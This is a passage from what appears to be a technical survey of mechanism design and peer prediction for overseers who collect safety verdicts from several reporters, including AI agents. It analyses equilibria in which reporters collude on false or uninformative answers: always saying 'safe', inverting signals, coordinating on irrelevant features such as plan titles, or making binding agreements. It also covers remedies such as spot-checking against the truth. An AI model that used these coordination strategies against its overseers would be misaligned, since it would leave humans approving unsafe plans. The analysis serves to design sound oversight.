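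Bayesian monotonicity is necessary for much the same reason as Maskin's condition. Suppose a mechanism fully implements *f*, and let the agents play its good equilibrium as if they had the signals that α assigns them. The outcome is wrong, so this cannot be an equilibrium, and some agent must gain by sending a different message. The alternative rule *y* gives the outcomes that message would produce. The agent could also have sent that message in the good equilibrium, but could not have gained by doing so.

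Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler started this line of work in 1986. They complained that economists sometimes dismissed the problem by assuming that the honest equilibrium would "somehow be the salient equilibrium" (quoted in Barlo and Dalkıran, *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, 2022). Postlewaite and Schmeidler's sufficiency result covered cases where any one agent's information can be deduced from the pooled information of the others. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava relaxed this condition in 1989 but needed a stronger form of incentive compatibility. In 1991 Matthew Jackson showed that incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are together necessary and sufficient for full implementation when there are at least three agents, every combination of signals is possible, and at least two agents would always prefer a different outcome.

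Jackson's mechanism resembles Maskin's. If nobody objects, the overseer applies the target rule to the reported signals. If one agent objects, it may substitute another rule, but only one that would not have benefited it if everyone had been honest. If several agents object, a contest of numbers decides who chooses the outcome. The contest is essential because, if the overseer merely offered tickets to everyone, all three reporters could say "safe" and buy one. Each would earn 1.25 and none would want to change, so the tickets would fail to break the false consensus.

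The inverted equilibrium is much harder to remove. An honest colleague says "safe" with probability 0.68 or 0.32, depending on which signal the reporter saw. If the colleague inverts, these two probabilities swap. So any ticket that loses money under honesty, whichever signal its buyer saw, also loses money under inversion.

No mechanism can remove the false consensus here. The two states are equally likely and the signals are equally accurate in both, so reversing every signal leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that, in any equilibrium of any mechanism, each reporter that saw "safe" instead does what it would have done after seeing "unsafe", and vice versa. Every reporter faces the same odds as before and cares only about reward, so the new strategies are also an equilibrium. If the mechanism's answer always matched the majority of signals in the original equilibrium, it always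 contradicts the majority in the new one.

This result depends on the symmetry. Suppose instead that 70% of plans are safe. If everyone is honest, a reporter expects a colleague to say "unsafe" with probability at most 0.58, even if it saw "unsafe" itself. If everyone inverts, a reporter that saw "safe" expects a colleague to say "unsafe" with probability 0.74. A ticket that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the colleague says "unsafe" would therefore lose money on average for any reporter under honesty, but make money on average under inversion for a reporter that saw "safe".

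### Information about other reporters

Yan studies whether a designer can break such a symmetry by telling agents something about each other. In Yan's example, the company board consults two analysts, a compliance officer and a chief executive. Only the analysts have signals about demand. The board wants to invest if both analysts saw high demand, keep the status quo if only the senior one did, and leave the market otherwise.

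The compliance officer likes the status quo best and investment least. If the analysts always say "high", the officer can propose keeping the status quo when both say "high" and investing otherwise. This proposal raises the officer's expected payoff from −1 to 2 under the deception and leaves it unchanged under honesty. The officer can make a similar proposal if the analysts always say "low". Nobody can break the equilibrium in which both analysts always lie, because the two kinds of demand signal are symmetric.

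Yan then gives the chief executive, who likes investment best and leaving least, a clue about what the junior analyst saw. The clue need only be right more than half the time. If it points to "high", the executive thinks it more likely that both analysts saw "high" than that both saw "low", and can propose swapping the outcomes for those two pairs of reports. The swap would hurt the executive if the analysts were honest and help if they were lying. If the clue points to "low", swapping the outcomes for the two mixed pairs has the same effect.

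The board must know which clue the executive received, because Yan analyses the mechanism separately for each value of the clue. If only the executive knew, an executive whose clue pointed to "low" could propose the swap meant for "high" and gain from it even when the analysts were honest. The lying equilibrium would also survive in any mechanism, by the same symmetry argument as before, because reversing the clue along with the analysts' signals leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Yan's method therefore works when the overseer has some independent evidence about a reporter's signal, however weak, and an agent with a stake in the decision who can act on that evidence.

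Yan proves that extra information never makes partial implementation easier and can make it harder, since an agent that knows more about the others may find more occasions to lie. In the general result, therefore, only agents for whom honesty is a dominant strategy receive clues. Each deception that nobody could otherwise expose also requires a different one of these agents.

### The objection to integer games

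When agents want different outcomes, the contests in Maskin's and Jackson's mechanisms leave them with no best choice. This removes unwanted equilibria, but the theory doesn't predict what the agents will do instead. An unwanted result can still happen without being an equilibrium, so a proof of this kind should give an overseer little reassurance.

A *modulo game* avoids unlimited numbers. Each of *n* agents names a number from 1 to *n*, and the remainder when the sum is divided by *n* determines who wins. Whatever the others name, each agent has one number that would make it the winner, so the agents cannot settle on fixed numbers if they want different outcomes. But if they all pick their numbers at random, each wins with probability 1/*n* whatever number it names, so this is an equilibrium, and its outcome may be wrong.

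Jackson's 1992 critique includes an example, with two agents, four outcomes and a monotonic target, where no finite mechanism avoids this problem. Any finite mechanism that gives the right result in every equilibrium without randomising also has a randomised equilibrium that can give a wrong one. The target is unusually unwelcome to the agents, since in one of the two states it gives them an outcome that is the worst, or tied for worst, for both.

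Finite mechanisms are even weaker when reporters care only about reward, because there is always at least one equilibrium in which the reports ignore the signals, as the next section shows. Jackson's positive theorem does not contradict this, because its contest of numbers is a game without an equilibrium.

### A chain of small fines

Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima answered the objection in 1992 with finite mechanisms that don't rely on a contest of numbers. These mechanisms achieve only *virtual implementation*, which delivers the target outcome with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. This weaker goal doesn't require Maskin monotonicity. The agents' preferences must still vary with the state, but they don't have to vary in a way that involves the target outcome.

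A simplified version of their construction shows how it works. Three reporters all know whether a plan is safe, and all want it approved either way. Approval is worth 5 to each of them if the plan is safe and 10 if it is unsafe, perhaps because the unsafe feature benefits them. The overseer wants to approve only safe plans. This target is not monotonic, because approval is more attractive to every reporter when the plan is unsafe, which is when the overseer wants to reject it, so exact full implementation in Nash equilibrium is impossible.

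The overseer asks each reporter to choose between approval of the plan and rejection plus a payment of 7. It also asks each to say 1,000 times, in numbered rounds, whether the plan is safe. The reporters submit all their answers at once. With probability 1%, the overseer picks a reporter at random and carries out that reporter's choice. Otherwise it picks one of the 1,000 rounds at random and follows the majority in that round.

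A reporter's choice of package reveals the state, because 7 is worth more than approval of a safe plan and less than approval of an unsafe one. The overseer checks each reporter's 1,000 statements against the choice made by one of its colleagues, so a reporter's own choice cannot affect its fines. There are two:

- 0.02 for a reporter whose statements depart from the colleague's choice in an earlier round than anyone else's, or in the same round as the earliest other departure;
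- 0.00001 for every statement that departs from it.

Suppose the plan is unsafe. Each reporter does strictly better by choosing its package honestly, whatever the others do, because the choice matters only when the overseer carries it out. All three therefore choose approval, and the overseer checks their statements against "unsafe".

Suppose a reporter is considering saying "safe" in round 1. If at least one colleague also says "safe" in that round, switching to "unsafe" saves the reporter the fine of 0.02, because a colleague will have departed earlier. The switch may change the round 1 majority from "safe" to "unsafe", but the overseer uses that round with probability 0.99/1,000, so the expected loss is at most 0.0099. If both colleagues say "unsafe", the reporter's vote doesn't affect the majority, and switching saves at least 0.00001. Honesty in round 1 is therefore strictly better in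 every case.

Once all three know that nobody will lie in round 1, the earliest possible lie is in round 2, and the same calculation rules it out. Repeating the calculation for each later round, up to round 1,000, rules out every lie. The proof also covers randomised strategies. The verdict is right 99% of the time, and nobody pays a fine.

The fines never exceed 0.03 per reporter, although approval of the unsafe plan is worth 10, because the overseer has divided one large temptation into 1,000 small ones. But the reporters must trust one another to follow the argument through 1,000 steps, and the economists Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal questioned in 1992 whether people would. The fines make every lie unprofitable for a reporter acting alone, but they barely reduce the gain from lying together. If all the reporters said "safe" throughout, each would earn 9.97, compared with 0.1 under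 honesty, and any two of them could secure 9.97 each by agreeing to do the same.

### Exact implementation with a finite mechanism

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, achieve the target exactly without a contest of numbers. They assume complete information, finitely many states, and a designer who can use lotteries and money. Under these conditions, a finite mechanism can make every equilibrium, including randomised ones, give the right answer if and only if the target is Maskin monotonic. Two agents are enough, and no money changes hands in equilibrium. With three or more agents, the threatened payments can be as small as the designer likes, provided the target is Maskin monotonic even without payments.

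Each agent reports its own preferences and, separately, a list of everyone's preferences. The designer draws two agents and checks whether their lists match. It also checks whether the first agent's report of its own preferences *challenges* the second's list, by calling for an outcome that the first agent would like less than the target if that list were true. If the lists match and there is no challenge, the designer carries out the target for the listed preferences. Otherwise, with at least a small probability, it uses the agents' reports of their own preferences to choose between lotteries, which gives them a strict incentive to report those preferences honestly. An agent also pays a separate penalty if its list disagrees with what another agent reports about itself.

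Suppose the agents all list the same false preferences and the result is wrong. By monotonicity, some agent then gains by challenging the list. A challenge makes the lotteries possible, so every agent wants to report its own preferences honestly. The penalties then make everyone's list match those honest reports, so the lists must be true, which contradicts the assumption that they were false. The lotteries serve the same purpose as Maskin's whole numbers, but they always leave each agent a best choice.

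The mechanism works for well-meaning reporters that know the state. It fails for reporters that care only about reward, and for the three that want an unsafe plan approved, because both cases violate monotonicity. Later work relaxes the assumption about motives by letting reporters present evidence or by assuming they slightly prefer honesty.

### Slight uncertainty about the state

Some designers avoid monotonicity by refining the equilibrium concept instead. If they can assume that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, or that agents behave rationally at every stage of a sequential mechanism, they can implement almost any target that depends on preferences. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, show how fragile this is. In their example, one player chooses a row and the other a column:

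| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *a* | *a* |
| **Bottom** | *b* | *c* |

The designer wants *a* in state 1 and *c* in state 2. The row player always ranks *c* first, then *a*, then *b*. The column player ranks *a* first in both states, but prefers *b* to *c* in state 1 and *c* to *b* in state 2. In state 1 the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives *a*. Top and Left is still an equilibrium in state 2, but Left is now weakly dominated by Right. The column player's choice matters only if the row player chooses Bottom, and then Left gives *b* while Right gives *c*, which the column player now prefers. If weakly dominated strategies are excluded, the only equilibrium in state 2 is Bottom and Right, which gives *c* as the designer wants.

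Now suppose the column player is almost certain of state 2. The row player might choose Top in state 2 and Bottom in state 1. Against that strategy, Left is better than Right, because the column player's choice affects the outcome only in state 1, where the column player prefers *b*. However small the column player's doubt, Left is no longer dominated, and the unwanted equilibrium returns.

Chung and Ely prove that, if agents' indifferences do not vary with the state, a target that survives every such small doubt must be Maskin monotonic, whatever mechanism the designer uses. Their proof relies on agents being slightly unsure of their own preferences, and they find much less cause for concern when agents know their own preferences and are unsure only of others'. This exception does little to help an overseer with well-meaning reporters, because which verdict such a reporter prefers depends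 on whether the plan is safe, and the reporter can be wrong about that.

Sequential mechanisms have the same weakness. A designer could ask two reporters for the state and, if they disagree, make one of them choose between packages like those above. The choice shows who was right, and large fines and bonuses then reward a true objection and punish a false one. With perfect information, this can implement even the non-monotonic target. With slight uncertainty, a reporter surprised by a colleague's objection may conclude that its own information was wrong, and then its choice no longer reveals the state. Kunimoto and Tercieux showed in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (2009) that only monotonic targets can still be implemented under such uncertainty, and they developed the result in a 2012 paper with Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and Richard Holden.

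Requiring robustness can also mean that partial implementation is possible only if full implementation is. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, consider a designer who needs only one equilibrium to be good, but wants it to stay good despite small errors in the assumptions about agents' beliefs. A target is *continuously implementable* if some mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the right outcome for the agents in the designer's model and approximately the right outcome for any agents whose beliefs are close to theirs.

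*Rationalizable* strategies provide the link to full implementation. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' strategies, where those strategies must also be best replies to some beliefs, and so on without end. Every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, so requiring the right outcome from all rationalizable strategies is stricter than requiring it from all equilibria.

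If a finite mechanism meets that stricter requirement, the target is continuously implementable. The proof in Oury and Tercieux's *Supplement to "Continuous Implementation"* (2012) uses the fact that agents whose beliefs are close enough to those of the agents in the model have no additional rationalizable messages. Any equilibrium they play therefore still gives the right outcome.

*Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2022) shows that any continuously implementable target is fully implementable in a strict version of rationalizable strategies, but that a target can meet this condition without being continuously implementable. *Continuous implementation with local payoff uncertainty* (2015) also lets the designer be slightly wrong about payoffs, and shows that, for finite mechanisms, a target is then continuously implementable if and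 only if it is fully implementable in rationalizable strategies.

Whether a mechanism is robust depends on what counts as a small error by the designer. An agent has beliefs about the state, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. If the designer is nearly right about every level of these beliefs, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai find that a direct mechanism is robust, roughly, whenever honesty is a strict equilibrium. The three-reporter scheme meets this condition. If the designer is nearly right only about the lower levels, robustness requires honesty to be each agent's only rationalizable strategy. The scheme does not meet this condition, because saying "safe" after seeing "unsafe" is a best reply to colleagues who always say "safe". A remote suspicion of bias made Pei and Strulovici's investigators fail in the same way.

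## Why unchecked reports always leave an uninformative equilibrium

A reward for matching keeps the three reporters honest because safe and unsafe plans are equally common. When one answer is much more likely in advance, honesty may not be an equilibrium. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) consider a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases a buyer with probability 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.45. A disappointed buyer still thinks there is a 0.54 probability that the next buyer will be pleased. If reviewers earn a reward for matching each other, the disappointed buyer therefore does best by claiming to be pleased.

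### Scoring a report as a forecast

Miller and colleagues solve this problem by treating each report as a forecast of what another reviewer will say. From the probabilities above, the overseer can calculate that a pleased buyer should expect another buyer to be pleased with probability 0.71. It therefore enters a forecast of 0.71 on behalf of a reviewer who reports "pleased", and 0.54 on behalf of one who reports "disappointed". It then compares this forecast with another reviewer's report.

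To reward the forecast, the overseer uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect the highest score when they state the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the report that arrived. If the other reviewer is honest, a disappointed buyer's expected scores are:

- for an honest report, 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
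- for a false report, 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

The scores are negative, but the overseer can add the same amount to all of them without changing the comparison.

The same reasoning works for any proper scoring rule. When the other reviewer is honest, an honest report leads the overseer to enter a forecast that matches the reporter's own belief about the other's report, and no other forecast scores better on average. Honesty is a strict equilibrium as long as different signals lead to different beliefs about the other reviewer's report, which Miller and colleagues show is true for almost all probabilities. The overseer can also multiply every score by a number large enough that the reward for honesty outweighs the effort of a careful examination or a limited outside interest in the verdict.

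All of this assumes that the other reviewer is honest. If everyone always says "pleased", each reviewer scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, and one who switched to "disappointed" would score ln 0.54 = −0.62. "Always pleased" is therefore an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty, which averages −0.63. "Always disappointed" is also an equilibrium, but it scores lower than honesty.

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) list every equilibrium of schemes like this one. They assume two possible signals, positively correlated between reporters, and score each reporter against a randomly chosen colleague. There are always between seven and nine equilibria, and in each one all the reporters use the same strategy. In their example, a restaurant satisfies somewhere between 40% and 80% of its customers, and there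 are seven equilibria. In one, every customer reports satisfaction with probability 0.594, whatever the meal was like. Customers who always report satisfaction earn 0.715 on average, more than the 0.52 that honest customers earn.

### A game without signals

Suppose that each reporter chooses from a finite list of reports and cares only about its reward, which depends only on the reports. Then, whatever formula sets the rewards, there is an equilibrium in which no report depends on any signal.

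The proof starts with reporters who receive no signals. They still choose reports and receive rewards that depend on everyone's choices, so they are playing an ordinary finite game. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Let *q*ᵢ be the probabilities with which reporter *i* chooses each report in one such equilibrium.

Now give the signals back, and let every reporter go on choosing its report at random according to *q*ᵢ, whatever it has seen. Reporter *i*'s signal *t*ᵢ may reveal a great deal about the plan and about what the others saw. It reveals nothing about what they will say, because their reports no longer depend on what they saw. If *r*ᵢ is reporter *i*'s reward, *m* a report it might send and *m*₋ᵢ the reports of the others, then

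E[*r*ᵢ(*m*, *m*₋ᵢ) | *t*ᵢ] = E[*r*ᵢ(*m*, *m*₋ᵢ)]

for every signal and every report. Each report is worth exactly what it was worth in the game without signals. Since *q*ᵢ was a best reply there, it is a best reply here, and the reporters are in equilibrium.

The reports contain no information, as with "always safe", so no aggregation rule can do better than a guess made before anyone looked at the plan. Full implementation is therefore impossible for any target rule that depends on the signals.

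The proof places almost no limits on what a report can be. A report may include a confidence level, a prediction about the other reporters, a bet on what they will say, or a written argument of limited length, provided that the overseer rewards the argument without checking it against the world. The reporters may also exchange messages over several rounds, since a complete plan for the exchange can count as one report. The number of possible signals does not matter either, although it does matter for other equilibria. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study reporters that see a finely graded signal but can give only one of two answers. In several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria that exist with two-valued signals then disappear, but an equilibrium that ignores the signals is unaffected.

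The proof doesn't cover forecasts that can take any value between 0 and 1, because there are infinitely many of them, but allowing such forecasts doesn't necessarily remove the uninformative equilibrium. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) considers agents that make forecasts in turn and earn rewards based on how their forecasts compare with a later agent's. If each agent expects the later ones to give the same uninformative forecast, its best reply is to give that forecast too, even after an earlier agent has given a different one.

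A designer can avoid this result only by dropping one of its assumptions. Jackson's contest of numbers does this by allowing infinitely many reports, but more promising options are to use reporters that care about the verdict, or to check some reports against the truth, as a later section discusses.

### Peer scoring for two AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues include a small example of peer scoring in their framework for AI agents. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two agents has a private type, H or L. In state 1 both are H. In state 0 one is H and the other is L, with each agent equally likely to be L. The human gets a payoff of 1 if both agents take action 1 in state 1 or action 0 in state 0, and a payoff of 0 otherwise. Both agents prefer action 1 in either state.

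The agents report their types, and the designer prescribes action 1 for both if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. Any other action carries an unlimited penalty. A further adjustment cancels each agent's preference for action 1, so the only thing left for an agent to care about is how its report scores against the other's:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
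| **Agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

These scores come from a proper scoring rule. If the other agent reports honestly, an H agent expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L, because it believes that the other is H with probability 2/3. An L agent knows that the other is H, so it gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the human always gets 1 and each agent averages 2/3.

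The published scores also produce unwanted equilibria. Suppose agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L. Agent 1 earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching, while agent 2 earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching. Each agent therefore does strictly worse by switching alone, whatever its type. The designer always prescribes action 0, which is right only in state 0, so the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

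In another equilibrium, each agent ignores its type and reports H with probability 5/6. If one agent does this, the other earns 5/6 × 7/9 + 1/6 × 1/9 = 2/3 by reporting H and 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 by reporting L, so neither has a reason to change. The human again gets 1/2, and the agents earn the same on average as they would by being honest.

The agents could do better still with a binding agreement to always report H. Each would then earn 7/9, and the designer would prescribe action 1 in both states, which again gives the human 1/2. Without enforcement, the agreement would collapse because either agent could earn 1 by switching to L. Such an agreement would matter if AI agents can make credible commitments to each other, which UK AISI considers possible.

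Stronger incentives do not remove the uninformative equilibrium. Bergemann et al. multiply all the scores by a constant, which can be as large as the designer likes because rewards for AI agents need not cost anything. A larger constant raises the penalty for lying to an honest colleague, but it also raises the penalty for leaving the other equilibria by the same factor.

Agents that behave differently can be in equilibrium here because their types are negatively correlated. An agent is H with probability 3/4, but only with probability 2/3 if the other is H. An agent therefore does best to report L when it is sure the other will report H, and H when it is sure the other will report L. With positively correlated signals, as in the three-reporter example, the constant equilibria are those where everyone reports the same thing. Inversion is not an equilibrium in this two-agent example, because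 an H agent facing an inverting colleague would earn 1/3 by reporting H and −1/3 by reporting L.

### Making the other equilibria pay less

A designer who cannot remove every uninformative equilibrium can try to make honest reporting earn more than the ones that remain. Rewards for matching another report usually make honesty earn less. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example in which a plumber's clients report whether the service was good. A client earns $1.54 for a "good" that matches another client's report and $2.62 for a "bad" that matches. Honest clients earn about $1.40 on average, but each would earn $1.54 if they all always said "good" and $2.62 if they all always said "bad".

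Jurca and Faltings therefore compare each report with several others and pay the most when all but one of them agree with it. Suppose the running example has a fourth reporter, and each reporter earns 1 if exactly two of its three colleagues agree with it, 0.01 if none does, and nothing otherwise. When the others are honest, an honest report earns 0.33 on average and a false one 0.16. If everyone always says "safe", they all earn nothing, but a reporter that switched to "unsafe" would earn 0.01, so "always safe" is no longer an equilibrium.

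A scheme that keeps reporters honest and discourages unanimity needs at least four reporters. To keep a reporter honest, it must favour "unsafe" at some number of "safe" reports among the reporter's colleagues and "safe" at some higher number. To discourage unanimity, it can't favour "unsafe" when all the colleagues say "unsafe", or "safe" when they all say "safe". Both numbers must therefore lie between zero and the number of colleagues. With three reporters, each has two colleagues, so the only number available is 1. A fourth reporter makes both 1 and 2 available.

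But suppose three of the four reporters always say "safe" and the fourth always says "unsafe". Each of the three agrees with exactly two colleagues, so it earns 1, while the fourth earns 0.01. Any reporter that switched alone would earn 0, so this is an equilibrium. The majority always says "safe", and the three reporters in it earn three times as much as they would by being honest.

Jurca and Faltings prove that any scheme of this type has an uninformative equilibrium if honesty is a strict equilibrium, there are two possible reports, and rewards depend only on how many colleagues give each. Because honesty is a strict equilibrium, there must be some number *k* such that "safe" pays more when *k* colleagues say it. Suppose *k* + 1 reporters always say "safe" and the rest always say "unsafe". Those saying "safe" would lose by switching, because each has *k* colleagues who say "safe". If those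 saying "unsafe" wouldn't gain by switching, this is an equilibrium. Otherwise, "safe" also pays more when *k* + 1 colleagues say it, so we can move one more reporter to "safe" and check again. This process ends at the latest when everyone says "safe". Unlike the general proof, this one finds an equilibrium that requires no randomising.

Jurca and Faltings's weaker goal is to make honesty *Pareto-optimal* among the equilibria, meaning that no other equilibrium makes some reporters better off without making others worse off. In the four-reporter version, the overseer can move the payment of 0.01 from the lone dissenter to unanimous agreement. The reporter that always said "unsafe" then does better by joining the other three, so the split between them is no longer an equilibrium. "Always safe" becomes an equilibrium again, but it pays only 0.01. Jurca and Faltings also find that making honesty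 Pareto-optimal can cost the overseer much less than making it the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy.

They consider only strategies without randomising, arguing that random ones are too complicated to be likely in practice. In the four-reporter example, this restriction excludes an important equilibrium. If all four toss fair coins, each has a 3/8 chance of agreeing with exactly two colleagues, so each earns about 0.38 and cannot do better by changing its own strategy. Honest reporters earn 0.33, so all four prefer the coin tosses, even though these contain no information about the plan. The restriction is harder to defend for AI reporters because randomising is easier for software than for people.

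If reporters can tell one another what they saw before they report, no scheme can make honesty a strict equilibrium. Once a reporter knows what the others will say, the same report earns it the most whether it saw "safe" or "unsafe", and that report can't be honest in both cases.

Kong and colleagues take random strategies into account. They choose the scoring rule so that reporters earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other except the two constant ones. They then fine each reporter whenever all the other reporters agree with one another. A reporter cannot affect its own fine, so the fines don't change the set of equilibria, but they make reporters earn little in the constant ones.

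In the running example with three reporters, no fine makes honesty the most rewarding strategy. A reporter's two colleagues agree 68% of the time if they are honest, half the time if they toss coins, and always if they give constant reports. A fine of *F* lowers the honest reward from 0.68 to 0.68 − 0.68*F*, the constant reward from 1 to 1 − *F*, and the coin-tossing reward from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5*F*. Honesty beats constant reporting only if *F* is above 1, and it beats coin tossing only if *F* is below 1. With eleven reporters, all ten colleagues of an honest reporter agree only 10.7% of the time. A fine of 1 then leaves honest reporters with 0.57, coin tossers with 0.50 and constant reporters with 0.

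Kong and colleagues estimate that no more than 30 reporters are needed, even in a fairly unfavourable case where the chance of one signal lies anywhere between 50% and 90%. Their result also requires that the overseer know the probabilities and that one signal be more common overall than the other. In the running example the two signals are equally common, so reporters earn as much by inverting their reports as by being honest.

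### Paying for information instead of agreement

If reporters judge many similar plans, the overseer can measure how often they would agree regardless of the plan. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reward agreement on the same question and subtract a term for this blind agreement. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses a simple version of this rule in a scheme for buying data. Two reporters earn their average agreement on the same question minus their average agreement across different questions.

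In the three-reporter example, two honest reporters agree 68% of the time on the same plan. If one report is about one plan and the other about another, they agree half the time, so the reward is 0.18:

| What all three do | Agreement, same plan | Agreement, different plans | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
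| Report the opposite of the signal | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

"Always safe" is still an equilibrium, as the general proof requires, but it is much weaker than under the original matching reward. There, if the others always said "safe", a reporter would lose half its reward by being honest. Now it gets 0 whatever it reports, so it loses nothing by being honest, and it gains if there is any chance that the others are honest too.

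Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why rules like this favour honesty. Their approach rewards each reporter according to the *mutual information* between its reports and a colleague's, which measures how far the two sets of reports are from statistical independence. One version adds up, over the four possible pairs of answers, the gap between how often the pair occurs and how often it would occur by chance. Honest reporters both say "safe" 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The gap is 0.09 for each of the four pairs, so the total is 0.36, compared with 0 when each reporter always gives the same answer.

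A reporter's strategy turns its signals into reports without any further look at the plan, and processing data in this way can never increase its mutual information with something else. If *X* is the reporter's signal, *s*(*X*) the report it makes of it, and *Y* a colleague's report, then

*MI*(*s*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *MI*(*X*; *Y*)

whatever the colleague is doing. No strategy therefore earns more than honesty. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, although the overseer needs a large number of similar questions to estimate the mutual information.

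Inversion is an equally good strategy because it loses no information. A reporter that swaps "safe" and "unsafe" only relabels its data, so the mutual information stays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that an overseer that doesn't know how common each signal is cannot always reward honesty more than inversion. Suppose it knows that 70% of plans belong to one category but not whether that category is "safe" or "unsafe". Honest reporters in a world where 70% of plans are safe send the same reports, with the same frequencies, as inverting reporters in a world where 70% are unsafe. Any scheme must therefore reward these two groups equally, and a scheme that favours honesty in the first world must favour inversion in the second.

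An overseer that knows which category is more common can tell the two apart, which is why a ticket could break the inverted equilibrium when 70% of plans were known to be safe. For an overseer without this knowledge, Kong and Schoenebeck propose the Disagreement Mechanism, in which reporters give both their signal and a forecast of the others' signals. It rewards each reporter for agreeing with others but reduces everyone's reward when the group as a whole disagrees too little. Honesty then earns more than any other equilibrium in which all reporters use the same strategy, except relabellings of honesty, which earn the same.

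Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelled equilibria as unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. This is plausible for reporters that start out with an ordinary understanding of "safe" and "unsafe". But the rewards are the same if the reporters swap the two words, so they do nothing to support that understanding. The overseer relies on the reporters to use the words in their ordinary sense, which the scheme assumes and cannot check.

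### Agreements that pay more than honesty

When the honest equilibrium gives every reporter a higher payoff than any other equilibrium, the reporters have no shared reason to leave it. A later section examines whether reporters tend to settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them. If they do, they will be honest. But the higher payoff doesn't guarantee honesty, because a reporter that expects the others to ignore the evidence still can't do better by using it.

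The cost of examining a plan makes this problem worse. Suppose looking at a plan costs a reporter 0.05 under the last scheme. If all three look and report honestly, each earns 0.13 after costs. If the other two always say "safe" without looking, a reporter that looks earns nothing and loses 0.05. Always saying "safe" without looking is therefore a strict equilibrium again for a reporter deciding whether to look. Kong and Schoenebeck accept this limit. They consider it too much to ask for effort from an agent that expects none from anyone else.

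Even when the honest equilibrium gives the highest average or total pay, some reporters may also earn more in another equilibrium. In the example from Bergemann and colleagues, the agent that always reports L earns 1, compared with 2/3 under honesty, while the other agent earns 1/9. The first agent has no reason to help restore the honest equilibrium, and the second cannot restore it alone.

Ranking equilibria also does not address joint departures from them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude to earn more. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer scoring to language models. It has theorems about a participant that deceives alone, and describes collusion as a problem that needs further research.

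These rankings also cover only strategies that use the signals in the model, but real reporters see much more. Suppose half of all plans have a title with an even number of letters, and that this is unrelated to safety. The three reporters could say "safe" for even titles and "unsafe" for odd ones. They would always agree on the same plan and agree half the time across different plans, so the rule that gives honest reporters 0.18 would give them 0.50. A reporter that switched back to reporting its signal honestly would receive 0, since its reports would match the others' only by chance. The title strategy is therefore a strict equilibrium with almost three times the reward of honesty, although its verdicts are right only half the time.

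The data-processing argument still holds in this case, but it no longer implies that reporters do best by being honest about safety. Each reporter's information now includes both the title and its judgement of the plan, and the title is the part it most reliably has in common with the other reporters. A scheme that rewards shared information rewards whatever the reporters have most in common, so the overseer has to make sure by other means that this is the evidence about safety.

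## Changes to the set-up that remove unwanted equilibria

The uninformative equilibrium exists because the reporters care only about their rewards, and the rewards depend only on what they report. An overseer can change this by making the rewards, or what the reporters are able to say, depend on the truth. It can also use reporters that care about something else, such as honesty or the decision itself.

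### Checking some reports against the truth

Suppose the overseer in the three-reporter example checks each report against the true state with probability *p*. A checked reporter earns 1 if its report was right and 0 otherwise. An unchecked reporter earns 1 for matching another reporter chosen at random, as before.

If the other two reporters always say "safe" and the overseer checks a share *p* of reports, a reporter that has seen "unsafe" earns 0.8*p* on average by saying so, because it never matches anyone. It earns 0.2*p* + (1 − *p*) by saying "safe". Honesty therefore earns more only if the overseer checks more than 62.5% of reports, which is the threshold for removing the "always safe" equilibrium. The threshold for removing the inverted equilibrium is 37.5%.

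Paying a flat fee for unchecked reports works far better, because it removes the payment for agreement that sustained the bad equilibria. A report then affects the reporter's pay only if the overseer checks it, when an honest report earns 0.8 and a lie earns 0.2. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy at any positive rate of checking.

The general version of this result is due to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, whose subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". In their model, a careful evaluation takes effort, but evaluators can see irrelevant features, such as the number of grammatical mistakes in an essay, for free. If examining a plan costs a reporter 0.05, the three-reporter example requires these rates:

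| Pay for unchecked reports | Reports the overseer must check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | more than 16.7% | Honesty is dominant |
| Agreement | more than 59.7% | Honesty pays more than "always safe" |
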